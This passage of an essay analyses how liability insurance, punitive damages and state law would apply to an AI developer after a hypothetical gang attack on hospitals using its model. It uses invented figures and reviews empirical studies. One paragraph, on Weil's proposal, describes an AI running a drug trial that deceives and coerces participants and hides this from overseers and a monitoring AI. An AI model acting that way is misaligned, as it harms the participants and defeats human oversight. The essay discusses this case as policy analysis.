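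**The jury finds conscious disregard.** The jurors decide that the chief executive understood the danger, went ahead anyway and behaved despicably. The developer owes $4 billion. California still allows the insurers to contribute to the compensation, but not to the punitive damages. They pay $500 million toward the compensation, which exhausts the policy, so the bar on paying punitive damages doesn't change what they pay. The developer pays $3 billion of the remaining $3.5 billion and leaves $500 million unpaid.

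The insurers could also argue that a California court should follow the reasoning of the New Jersey talc ruling against Johnson & Johnson, which would release them from paying even the compensation. That would be hard to reconcile with California's distinction between recklessness and willfulness, but insurers would have good reason to try the argument with $500 million at stake.

**A court finds substantial certainty.** This finding would require more damaging evidence than a memo about what criminals could do. Suppose the memo attached logs showing that the gang was already testing the model against hospital systems, and the chief executive still left the gang's access open. The exclusion and section 533 would both apply, so the insurers would pay nothing. The developer would again pay $3 billion, leaving $1 billion unpaid.

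The families' jury wouldn't have to decide whether the deaths had been practically certain, so the insurers would need a separate case to prove that they had been. The families might well help the developer in that case by arguing that the chief executive, whom they had just called despicable, hadn't been sure that anyone would die.

**The parties settle before a verdict.** Suppose the families accept $1.5 billion. If the insurers think they would probably have to pay after a trial, they contribute the full $500 million and the developer adds $1 billion. If they think they have an even chance of avoiding payment, they may offer only $250 million, leaving the developer to pay $1.25 billion. Section 533 can apply to a settlement, so the developer would want the insurers to waive their defenses as part of the deal.

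| Outcome | Developer owes | Insurers pay | Developer pays | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers refuse to defend; jury then finds negligence | $2 billion | Nothing | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Insurers refuse to defend; jury then adds punitive damages | $4 billion | Nothing | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Negligence found | $2 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
| Conscious disregard found | $4 billion | $500 million | $3 billion | $500 million |
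| Substantial certainty found | $4 billion | Nothing | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Settlement before verdict | $1.5 billion | $250–500 million | $1–1.25 billion | Nothing |

The developer has only $3 billion, so it pays that amount whether the finding is conscious disregard or substantial certainty. If a finding of substantial certainty removes the insurance, the families bear the entire loss. A developer with $10 billion would pay $3.5 billion after a finding of conscious disregard and $4 billion after one of substantial certainty, and the families would collect in full either way.

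The table leaves out legal costs, which could continue for years if the insurers refuse to defend the developer. It also treats the insurers as a single company, although some might settle while others go to court.

### A reasoned and published change

Suppose instead that the chief executive sends the memo to a review committee, whose testers find that the filter stops only one attack in twenty. The developer adds account monitoring, amends its framework, and publishes a justification that explains why the company considers the risk to hospitals small, but the gang still attacks.

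The families would now struggle to prove despicable conduct by clear and convincing evidence. If the jury blames the developer at all, it would probably find negligence, and the developer would owe $2 billion instead of $4 billion. With its insurance intact, the developer would pay $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion.

The published justification might not preserve the developer's insurance, however. It would help against the exclusion and section 533, where the developer's honest beliefs count. It would not help at the accident stage if a California court looked only at whether the decision was deliberate, because a decision that a committee reviewed and the company announced is clearly deliberate. The developer would then pay the whole $2 billion itself, but it would still have avoided punitive damages, which is worth far more to it than the policy.

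The result depends on the justification being true. If the committee's tests had shown that the filter stopped most attacks, and the developer published the opposite, the families would have evidence of deceit on top of the original warning. The developer would also face penalties under SB 53, and the insurers on its other policies would argue that it had committed fraud.

### A change made by junior staff

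In another version, an engineer removes the filter to make the model respond faster. He has seen the warning, but nobody senior has, and the published framework still requires the filter.

Because no senior person shares the blame, the developer would probably owe only the $2 billion in compensation. It would also have a better argument that the attack was an accident. The families could sue it for supervising the engineer badly, a claim that closely resembles the one over the superintendent in *Ledesma*. If the accident argument succeeded, the insurers would pay $500 million and the developer $1.5 billion.

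The insurers would reply that a company counts as knowing what its employees learn at work. That shouldn't matter much here, because the engineer knew only of a serious risk, and recklessness remains insurable. It would matter if he had seen the logs showing the gang preparing its attack. Even then, the developer could argue that its liability was purely vicarious.

A developer can't use these arguments to defend a formal revision of its framework. Changing a published commitment normally takes senior approval, and SB 53 requires the company to explain the change in its own name. The junior-staff defense fits a safeguard that lapses without a formal decision, but a plaintiff would then ask why nobody senior noticed for seven months.

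### New York or Delaware law

New York and Delaware have different rules on insuring punitive damages, but the difference doesn't affect this example because compensatory damages alone would use up the $500 million under either state's law.

Delaware's courts allow insurance for fraud, so after a finding of substantial certainty, they might also allow it for harm that a company knew was coming. The policy's exclusion would still prevent payment unless the developer had persuaded its insurers to delete it. Without the exclusion, the families might collect an extra $500 million under Delaware law that California's section 533 would bar.

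Insurance coverage for compensatory damages is a little safer in New York after a finding of conscious disregard, because New York distinguishes between knowing of a risk and intending harm. That distinction helps less with the accident requirement, as the ghost-gun ruling suggests.

For a catastrophe of this size, the developer's lawyers should therefore worry more about which state's definition of an accident governs the policy than about where punitive damages are insurable. Hawaii's definition would be far better for the developer than California's.

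### What cover developers really have

A $500 million limit is high compared with publicly known limits. The highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks is $300 million, which would pay only 15% of the compensation in the example.

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the financial capacity to cover a catastrophe. A developer could also have no cover at all for a loss that the industry could easily afford, if its executives knew too much about the risk.

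Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing also warns that people could misuse Anthropic's models to create malware and attack infrastructure. An insurer that quoted such a passage to show that the company expected an attack would have weak proof, because a company selling shares has to tell investors about serious risks whether or not it thinks them likely, and a general warning to investors is very different from a memo about a particular filter. But developers that keep quiet about these dangers to please their insurers risk a lawsuit from shareholders.

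Sellers notes that the filing also discloses rising D&O costs and uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse others for certain losses without any maximum. If such indemnities applied to a catastrophe, Anthropic could owe money under its contracts as well as to the victims. General liability policies often exclude liabilities that a company takes on by contract.

The developers haven't published the policy wording, so outsiders can't tell from these figures how the policies treat deliberate conduct. They don't know, for instance, whether OpenAI's insurers agreed to a final-adjudication clause or whether Anthropic's general liability policy has an AI exclusion.

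The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to cover potential claims. The company could use such a reserve even for punitive damages, because the exclusions and public-policy bars that limit insurance would not apply. But the reserve would be the company's own money, so it would add nothing to the $3 billion in the example unless investors put in more.

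## Whether losing insurance would change a developer's decision

A developer that relaxes its hacking filter expects a gain, such as fewer customer complaints or an earlier release. The prospect of losing its insurance will deter it only if the added cost outweighs that gain. A small model gives a rough estimate of that cost.

### The cost of weakening a safeguard

The model needs four quantities, and the numbers are invented:

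- p0, the chance of a deadly attack during the policy year if the developer keeps the filter: 1%
- p1, the chance if it relaxes the filter: 2%
- H, the compensation it owes after an attack: $2 billion
- L, the policy limit: $500 million

The developer can pay whatever it owes, is liable for any attack, and pays the same premium regardless of what it does. Its expected cost is the chance of an attack multiplied by what an attack would cost it.

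If the insurers pay in every case, an attack costs the developer H − L, or $1.5 billion. The expected cost is $15 million with the filter in place and $30 million with it relaxed, so relaxing the filter adds $15 million to the developer's expected cost.

If the insurers pay only when the developer has kept the filter, keeping it still costs $15 million, but relaxing it costs 2% of the full $2 billion, or $40 million. The difference is $25 million, of which losing cover accounts for p1 × L, or $10 million.

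Relaxing the filter raises the expected harm to other people by $20 million (1% of $2 billion). A developer that stays insured therefore expects to pay too little, while one that loses its cover expects to pay slightly more than the harm it causes. Losing cover works like a $500 million fine for relaxing the filter, payable only if an attack follows.

This depends on careful developers keeping their insurance. If a California court holds that no deliberate release is an accident, the developer is uninsured whether or not it kept the filter. Relaxing the filter then costs it $20 million, and the lack of insurance adds only $5 million to the incentive to be careful.

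Punitive damages matter more. If the developer owes another $2 billion in punitive damages, but only when it weakened the filter, the expected cost of weakening it rises by $40 million, to $65 million if the insurers pay nothing or $55 million if they still pay toward the compensation. California's ban on insuring punitive damages adds to the cost only when the compensation is too small to exhaust the policy. If compensation and punitive damages were $100 million each, the developer would owe nothing if its insurers could lawfully pay both, but $100 million under the ban.

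Losing cover changes the decision only if the gain from relaxing the filter is in a fairly narrow range, between $15 million and $25 million when there are no punitive damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a projection that OpenAI would have $13 billion in revenue in 2025. At that rate, the $10 million difference is about seven hours of revenue. Executives who think the insurers have only a one-in-four chance of avoiding payment would count the difference as $2.5 million.

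### Harms larger than the company can pay

The developer in the $4 billion case could raise at most $3 billion. The table shows how losing $500 million of cover would affect the developer at different levels of damages, with the chance of an attack still at 2%.

| Developer owes | It pays with cover | It pays without cover | Expected cost that losing cover adds | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
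| $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $10 million | Nothing |
| $3.25 billion | $2.75 billion | $3 billion | $5 million | $250 million |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | Nothing | $500 million |

If damages exceed the company's assets plus the policy limit, $3.5 billion here, the company pays everything it has whether or not it is insured. The threat of losing cover then doesn't deter it, and if cover is lost, the victims go without the $500 million the insurer would have paid. Punitive damages can push a company past that point. This developer has a reason to protect its insurance if it owes only $2 billion in compensation, but not if it also owes $2 billion in punitive damages.

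Steven Shavell's 1986 economics article *The Judgment Proof Problem* analyzes the general problem. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent that harm or to buy insurance, since much of the premium would protect its victims rather than itself. If an attack would do $50 billion of damage, relaxing the filter adds $500 million to the expected harm but only $30 million to the developer's expected cost.

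One small effect, which Trout credits to the economist Randolph Beard, works in the other direction. If a company goes bankrupt, it would have lost the money it spent on precautions to its victims anyway, so precautions effectively cost slightly less than their price. For a developer with a 1% chance of ruin, a $10 million filter is effectively about $100,000 cheaper. Shavell pointed out that the effect matters less as disasters become less likely.

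### Whether the leading developers could pay

Trout, who works for the insurance startup AIUC, tested whether real developers are judgment-proof by asking which of them could survive a $20 billion liability. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Some airlines and nuclear operators hold policies in the low billions, and a few companies combine several such policies.

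Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay a large damages award, since each had assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Cohere and Mistral would probably go bankrupt, and much of what they own would be worth little to victims. Their value lies in algorithms and in employees, who can leave for a competitor because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses.

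Trout was less sure about Anthropic and OpenAI. Both might raise the money from investors, but a liability that large might deter investors. He thought xAI safer because it had Elon Musk's fortune to draw on. These judgments rest on figures from mid-2025, when Anthropic's valuation was about $60 billion. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, so it can probably raise far more now.

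He concludes, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness isn't the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if a law required OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He puts more weight on overconfidence and the race for market share. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

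The test is fair for disasters that insurers could cover, but it can't show that developers could pay for larger ones. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the failure of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damages. Even Alphabet might struggle to pay that much.

The overconfidence Trout describes also weakens the threat of losing cover, because executives act on their own estimate of the risk. If the true chance of an attack without the filter is 2% but the chief executive believes it is 0.1%, they will put the expected cost of losing cover at $500,000 instead of $10 million.

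### Premiums that respond to conduct

The example so far assumes a fixed premium. If the insurers could see whether the developer kept the filter, they could set the premium accordingly. Ignoring the insurers' own expenses, a fair price for $500 million of cover is $5 million a year with the filter and $10 million without it. Relaxing the filter would then add $15 million to the developer's expected uninsured losses and $5 million to its premium. The total of $20 million equals the increase in expected harm.

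The main lesson of Shavell's 1982 article *On Liability and Insurance* is that insurance needn't make companies careless if insurers can observe how careful the companies are and set premiums accordingly. When insurers can't observe this, they tend to sell only partial cover, which leaves the company with some of the loss and a reason to avoid it.

Responsive premiums also work where the threat of losing cover fails. If the law required the developer to carry $20 billion of insurance against a disaster at least that large, relaxing the filter would raise a fair premium from $200 million to $400 million. The developer would pay the increase every year, whether or not an attack happened, and the premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the danger rather than the chief executive's. The law would have to require this insurance because a company that can't pay such damages gains little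 by insuring against them.

The example assumes that the insurers notice the change. A developer that relaxes its filter three months after renewal might pay the old premium for another nine months. Trout also cites scholars who doubt that insurers make good regulators. They complain that some insurers have cut prices to win customers and some have rewarded companies for ticking boxes.

The nuclear industry offers a hopeful precedent for insurers monitoring safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) describes how American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that sells liability cover to power plants, employs engineers to inspect them. Members of the industry's mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which conducts its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the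 federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI insurer with similar access could find out about a relaxed filter well before any attack. Inspections may be less effective for AI, however, because a developer can alter a safeguard in an afternoon, while nuclear plants change slowly.

If insurers can price conduct this well, the argument for banning insurance against punitive damages becomes weaker. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998) that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability. If victims of a $100 million harm win only one time in four, a court should award $400 million when they do win, so that the company pays $100 million on average. Damages set this way are a price for risk, and insurers can cover them for the same reasons they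 cover compensation. A ban makes more sense when the purpose is to punish blameworthy conduct. The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey returned to the question in *Revisiting the Noninsurable Costs of Accidents* (2005).

A ban on this insurance can still strengthen deterrence if insurers can't see what the company is doing and the company is rich enough to pay the damages itself. Both could be true of a developer the size of Google that changed a safeguard halfway through a policy year without telling its insurer.

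### Weil's proposal for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, accepts that no court can collect damages large enough to deter the worst disasters. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes collecting damages earlier, after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

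If every deployment like this one ended in a successful lawsuit, developers would pay for the whole risk. If only one in ten did, Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning would call for an award of $20 billion, which some developers couldn't pay. Weil acknowledges a version of this problem. His proposal works badly if catastrophes tend to happen without earlier near misses, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do nothing to prevent large ones.

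The law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in such a case. Weil wants courts or legislatures to drop that requirement for these risks. The award he proposes is 200 times the compensation, far above the ratios that the U.S. Supreme Court usually allows. Judges may include potential harm when they calculate the ratio, but most of the potential victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe would not be plaintiffs.

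Insurability matters to the proposal for two reasons. First, a developer with $500 million and no insurance couldn't pay a $2 billion award, so it would be judgment-proof even for the near miss. Second, Weil wants developers to carry liability insurance that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models, partly to give a more cautious company a say in whether to release them. An insurer that might owe the $2 billion would have good reason to study the risk of catastrophe, and Weil and colleagues expect insurers would need to invest in testing models for it. But if state law bars insurers from paying punitive damages, they have no reason to price that risk.

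A legislature that adopts the proposal should therefore make these awards insurable at the same time. The awards require no wrongdoing, so the usual objection to insurance, that a wrongdoer should bear its own punishment, is weak here.

### Objections to the proposal

In a 2024 paper, Trout argues for a different arrangement, modeled on the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers would be liable without proof of fault for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They would have to insure against that liability, nobody else could be sued for it, and the law would cap the amount. He thinks unlimited liability would make premiums unaffordable, and that a cap far above $200 billion would mostly lead companies to reduce their activity rather than take more care. A cap doesn't weaken deterrence if it exceeds what the company could pay.

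Weil rejects the nuclear model. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system. A cap on liability would spare developers the part of the risk that most needs their attention. His approach still shares much with the nuclear model, including compulsory insurance and liability without fault. The two differ in how they treat harms too large for any insurer to cover.

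For those, Trout suggests that the government act as insurer and charge premiums based on risk. In the clinical trial example, the developer would pay up to $2 billion before deployment, without anyone having to wait for a near miss. But officials would have to estimate the 0.2% before anything had gone wrong. Weil's juries would at least know how the system had failed, though an estimate as small as 0.2% would still be little better than a guess, and doubling it would add another $2 billion to the award.

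Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, think tort law should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. They worry that courts develop rules too slowly and that reckless developers may ignore the threat of liability. Weil replies that a legislature can set the rules in advance and require insurance. This is a good answer, but it makes his proposal depend on legislation nearly as much as theirs.

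### Incentives to know less and write less

If insurance cover depends on what executives knew, they have a reason to avoid finding out about dangers. In the model, an executive who has already decided to relax the filter could first order a $1 million test. If the test revealed the danger and the executive went ahead anyway, the developer might lose its cover and owe punitive damages, at an expected cost of up to $50 million, so skipping the test looks cheaper.

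Skipping the test makes financial sense only for a developer that would ignore the result. A developer that would keep the filter after a bad result saves $15 million in expected losses by testing, even if its insurance is secure. Losing cover for knowing misconduct therefore discourages testing most among the companies that most need to test.

The warning in *Shell Oil* about unconfirmed suspicions and SB 53's rule on employees' reports partly close this gap, and a jury may treat a deliberate failure to test as conscious disregard. These rules work best when a developer already has a warning it could ignore, and are much less effective when nobody proposed the test in the first place.

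Employees may also change how they write. A lawyer could reasonably advise a safety team to write that criminals "could" misuse a model, never that they "will", and to raise serious concerns by phone. This would help the developer in court, but an engineer who joined later would have no record of the concerns. Trout cites *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, as evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders use legal tactics to escape liability.

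Published frameworks could become vaguer for the same reason. If a developer promises only "appropriate safeguards" in its framework and never mentions a hacking filter, it can remove the filter without amending the framework or publishing a justification. But the developer also gives up evidence that it took care, and an insurer or a large customer may ask for specific commitments.

Liability without fault would remove only part of a developer's incentive to stay ignorant. The families wouldn't have to prove what anyone knew, but Section 533 and the policy exclusions would still depend on the developer's knowledge. A better remedy is for insurers to make particular tests a condition of cover, so that a developer that skips them loses its insurance.

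### Proposals that require recklessness or intent

Some lawmakers would make a developer's knowledge matter even more. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to either publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

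Quartz (2026) reports that critical harms under the bill include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The bill would apply to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. OpenAI supported it, saying that such approaches focus on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems.

The bill would have a mixed effect in the model. A developer that kept its filter would owe nothing after an attack. If it recklessly relaxed the filter, its expected cost would be $30 million with insurance or $40 million without, so knowingly weakening a safeguard would cost more, relative to keeping it, than it does now. But a developer that relaxed the filter through mere carelessness would also owe nothing. Ignorance of the risk would let it avoid the entire judgment, not just avoid punitive damages and keep its insurance.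 The attack's victims would get nothing from the insurers either.

Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought the bill unlikely to pass and very weak. They noted that it required a public safety plan but included no way to enforce it. A competing bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that that bill went to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on February 18, and PPC Land reported a committee deadline of April 24.

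Anthropic's public proposals rely on regulation before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, compares AI models to airplanes. He wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, and the government to be able to block a model that fails. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Neither list includes a rule on liability or insurance.

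A power to block releases works regardless of how much money a developer has, so it could prevent catastrophes that the threat of losing cover can't. But the testers have to find the danger first. If a developer passed its tests in March and relaxed a safety filter in October, the threat of liability might be the only thing making it hesitate, unless the law required a new test for the change.

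## What studies show about punitive damages and insured defendants

Plaintiffs seldom win punitive damages, whereas in the model of the developer's choice, a company that relaxed its filter always owed them if an attack followed. *Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005* (Cohen and Harbacek, 2011), written for the US Justice Department's statistics bureau, analyzed a national sample of trials. Plaintiffs won 14,359 of about 25,000 tort and contract trials, and courts awarded punitive damages in 700, or 5%, of the trials plaintiffs won.

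One reason is that most plaintiffs don't ask for punitive damages. Among plaintiffs who asked and won, 30% received them, rising to 33% when an individual had sued a business. If the developer had that one-in-three chance of owing punitive damages after an attack, they would add about $13 million to the expected cost of weakening its filter, instead of $40 million.

This adjustment is rough because most plaintiffs have much weaker evidence than a memo in which the head of safety research predicts attacks on hospitals. Also, only 3% of the 439,341 civil cases in the 116 jurisdictions that reported totals ended in a trial, and the survey has no figures on what defendants paid to settle punitive claims.

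The median punitive award was $64,000, and 13% of awards were $1 million or more. In three-quarters of the trials with both kinds of damages, the punitive award was no more than three times the compensation. Higher ratios mostly occurred where losses were modest. In those trials, the median compensation was about $22,000 and the median punitive award was $352,000. These figures are two decades old and are a poor guide to awards after a catastrophe, but they suggest that the punitive awards of $145 million against State Farm and $200 million against Tesla were highly unusual.

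In *The Punitive Damages Calculus*, McMichael and Viscusi (2017) used verdicts from the same series of surveys to study state reforms. They found that caps make punitive awards smaller but no less common, while a lower standard of proof makes them larger and more common.

### How much survives a challenge

Cohen and Harbacek counted challenges to punitive awards but did not track their results. One side or the other filed a post-trial motion in 47% of the trials with punitive damages and an appeal in 29%. Among all trials that plaintiffs won, the figures were about 30% and 17%.

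Courts have sharply reduced some of the largest punitive awards. An appeals court cut the award against Johnson & Johnson in the talc case by more than half. A jury's $5 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill fell to about $500 million after the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* in 2008. The Court limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of the compensatory damages, relying on the median ratio between the two in past verdicts. Hersch and Viscusi argue in *Punitive Damages by Numbers* that this limit has no sound scientific basis. About half of past verdicts necessarily had ratios above the median, and some of them presumably punished much worse conduct than the rest.

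The maritime rule wouldn't bind a court hearing the hospital families' case. But a developer's lawyers would reasonably expect an appeals court to reduce a multibillion-dollar punitive award, so they would take the threat of one even less seriously.

### Whether punitive damages make companies safer

In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether punitive damages have a deterrent effect. He compared accidents and pollution in Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington, which he classed as not permitting punitive damages, with those in the rest of the country. If the threat of these damages makes companies careful, the four states should have had more of both.

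He also divided the other states by whether companies could insure against punitive damages. The table leaves out a few states whose rule was uncertain. Some of the rates are his counts divided by population.

| Measure | No punitive damages | Insurable | Not insurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–1992 | 10.1 | 16.7 | 10.8 |
| Facilities reporting cuts in toxic discharges | 36% | 36% | 36% |
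| Fall in total toxic releases, 1988–1992 | 32% | 27% | 40% |
| Deaths from medical mishaps per 100,000 people | 0.89 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| All accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 31.0 | 42.0 | 32.3 |
| Product liability premiums per resident | $7.63 | $6.78 | $8.94 |

The four states did about as well as the others, and on some measures better. Viscusi then ran regressions that controlled for differences such as income and industry mix, and still found no sign of deterrence. He concluded that lawmakers should abolish punitive damages against companies in safety and environmental cases.

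He attributes this to juries punishing too unpredictably for companies to respond sensibly. Suppose a company could spend $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a $3 billion disaster. The expected loss is $3,000, so the precaution costs more than it is worth. But if the disaster happens, jurors may compare $10,000 with $3 billion and call the company reckless. If an AI developer wrote down a calculation like this before removing its filter, the decision might have been sound, but the plaintiff's lawyers might still read the document aloud at trial.

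Exxon helped fund the research while it was fighting the *Valdez* award. That is a reason to check the work carefully, although Viscusi disclosed the grant and printed his data sources.

### Objections to the comparison

Four states are a small basis for a national conclusion, and more than half of their combined population lived in Michigan. The estimates are also imprecise. After Viscusi's adjustments, states that banned insurance for punitive damages had about 13 more chemical accidents each than the four comparison states, with a standard error of 154. The data are therefore compatible with anything from about 290 fewer accidents to 315 more. The average state had 665 accidents, so a deterrent effect that prevented two-fifths of them could have gone undetected.

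National companies cause a different problem for comparisons between states. A carmaker sells the same model in Michigan and Ohio, so if fear of punitive damages in Ohio leads it to fit better brakes, Michigan drivers benefit too. The two states would then have similar accident rates even if punitive damages prevented many accidents. The problem is smaller for chemical accidents and releases, which Viscusi chose partly because they are local, but a chemical company may well use one safety manual for all its plants. The objection is nearly decisive for AI, because a developer usually releases one model with one set of filters to the whole country. Comparing states then couldn't show whether punitive damages had made the developer more careful.

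Eisenberg (1998), in *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages*, addressed the statistical question. Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, rejected the premise that only deterrence can justify these awards, arguing that punishing wrongdoers for its own sake matters just as much. On this view, a state could have good reason to stop insurers from paying punitive damages even if the ban changed nobody's behavior. Viscusi (1998), in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages*, repeated that the awards impose substantial costs and that society would be better off without them.

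In 2007, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd reported that accidental death rates were lower where states had raised the standard of proof for punitive damages, the opposite of what deterrence theory predicts. Their study followed changes in state law over time, which is an improvement on comparing states at a single point, but most accidental deaths have little to do with decisions by company leaders.

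### Whether insurance makes a difference

Viscusi's grouping of states comes close to testing whether bans on insuring punitive damages deter misconduct. He reasoned that a ban would increase deterrence only if premiums didn't fully reflect a company's risk.

Viscusi's figures give only weak support for the bans. States that prohibited cover had fewer chemical accidents, fewer accidental deaths and larger cuts in toxic releases than states that allowed it. But Viscusi tested each group only against the four states without punitive damages, not against the other group. The gap in all chemical accidents nearly disappears after his adjustments, and accidents that injured or killed someone were equally common in both groups, at about 0.8 per 100,000 people.

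The gap in accidental deaths is more robust. After the adjustments, states that allowed cover had about six more deaths per 100,000 people than the four comparison states, while states that banned it had about one fewer. However, these figures include deaths from car crashes, and Viscusi did not adjust for how far people drive. In several states that allow cover, such as Montana and Wyoming, people drive long distances on fast rural roads.

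The grouping of states is also flawed. The totals suggest that New Hampshire is in both the four comparison states and one of the insurance groups, though it is too small to change the results much. More seriously, large companies could buy punitive wraps in Bermuda by the late 1980s, so some businesses in "uninsurable" states were probably insured against punitive damages.

A better study would follow companies before and after a state changed its rule, but few states have changed the rule for a company's own misconduct. The researchers would also need to know what coverage each company had bought, including any wrap, which state's law governed the policy, and whether compensatory damages alone would have used up the policy limit. Insurers and their customers keep most of this information private.

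The companies studied would have to operate mainly in one state. Nursing homes and local trucking firms might qualify, and inspectors already record their safety violations, which are better evidence of conduct than rare disasters. There are too few AI developers to study this way, and they operate too widely across states, so any result applied to them would have to come from other industries.

### Who pays when the defendant is a person

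The case for banning insurance for punitive damages assumes that defendants without insurance pay the damages themselves. Baker (2001) interviewed 39 personal injury lawyers in Connecticut for *Blood Money, New Money, and the Moral Economy of Tort Law* and found that individual defendants rarely do. The lawyers called money from a defendant's own pocket "blood money", and most avoided taking it in cases of ordinary carelessness. A defense lawyer described an unwritten rule that "you take the coverage and you go home."

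Part of the reason was practical. Collecting from an individual could mean waiting years for a verdict, and Connecticut law protected $75,000 of the equity in a debtor's home, along with most pensions. Many of the lawyers also thought it wrong to ruin someone over a mistake.

They made exceptions for drunk drivers, for some deaths, and for rich people who had bought too little insurance. One defendant had caused a car accident that left a boy in a coma. He had a $100,000 policy and about a dozen properties, and he eventually paid a significant sum himself. Other payments were almost symbolic. After a boy was paralyzed at a pool party where the supervising adults had let teenagers drink, his family took only about $25,000 beyond the homeowners' insurance.

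Baker found his subjects through referrals, and he warned that they were describing what they thought they did or what they wanted him to believe. When the first interviews sounded one-sided, he looked for dissenters and eventually found three plaintiffs' lawyers who would pursue personal assets in an ordinary case. But nobody he interviewed had heard of a defendant losing a home this way. He had also interviewed 30 lawyers in Florida, and lawyers in both states used punitive claims mainly as leverage for a settlement.

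Insurance records from Texas support the lawyers' account. *Physicians' Insurance Limits and Malpractice Payments* (Zeiler, Silver and colleagues, 2007) examined 9,525 malpractice claims against doctors that ended in a payment between 1990 and 2003. About 98.5% settled or closed within the limit of the doctor's primary policy. Apart from deductibles, doctors paid something beyond their insurance only 62 times in those 14 years.

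Silver, Hyman and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money*, extended the data to cover 1988 to 2005. Most of the claims are the same, so the study is more an update than a second test. Among 12,383 claims, they found 77 out-of-pocket payments totaling $15.9 million, while insurers paid about $3.8 billion. One claim in six closed at or just below the policy limit, which suggests that the limit often caps the payment. After a jury verdict, plaintiffs collected on average 87% of an award within the limit but only 15% of any amount above it.

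If Baker is right that lawyers make an exception for underinsured defendants, doctors with small policies should often have paid beyond their coverage. They did so in only 1.2% of claims with policies under $250,000, and Silver and colleagues doubt that the lawyers' moral code explains much. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Baker, Helland and Klick (2015) suggest that the code affects doctors when they buy insurance, by discouraging them from buying so little that lawyers would feel free to take their savings.

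### Why a large company is different

These findings probably don't carry over to a large AI developer. Lawyers who won't take an individual's home are unlikely to feel the same about a large company's cash. The debtor laws that protect homes also don't cover corporate assets such as data centers, and a company with billions of dollars is worth pursuing for years. Still, plaintiffs may not collect the full award even from a wealthy defendant. In related Texas research, Silver and colleagues found that winning plaintiffs collected about half of what juries awarded overall, with similar reductions for doctors and for institutions such as hospitals.

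For *Where's the Insurance in Mass Tort Litigation?* (2023), Baker interviewed 48 lawyers, mediators, brokers and others involved in lawsuits over products and disasters that hurt large numbers of people. Their accounts were nearly the opposite of what he had heard in Connecticut. Plaintiffs' lawyers based their demands on the injuries, their chances at trial and the company's finances. "I'm looking at their balance sheet, not their insurance," one told him. The company typically settled with its own money, then tried to recover it from its insurers.

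Unlike lawyers who sue individuals, these lawyers also did not soften their allegations to keep the insurers involved. They wanted dramatic complaints that would attract press coverage and new clients. A developer the size of Microsoft should therefore expect victims to accuse it of knowing misconduct from the start, and its insurers to cite that accusation when they refuse to pay.

The exception was a company close to insolvency. The Boy Scouts' bankruptcy plan depended on a settlement with its two main insurers, because victims would otherwise have waited years for their money. The developer with the $4 billion judgment is in a similar position, so its victims' lawyers would have to consider its insurance when writing their complaint.

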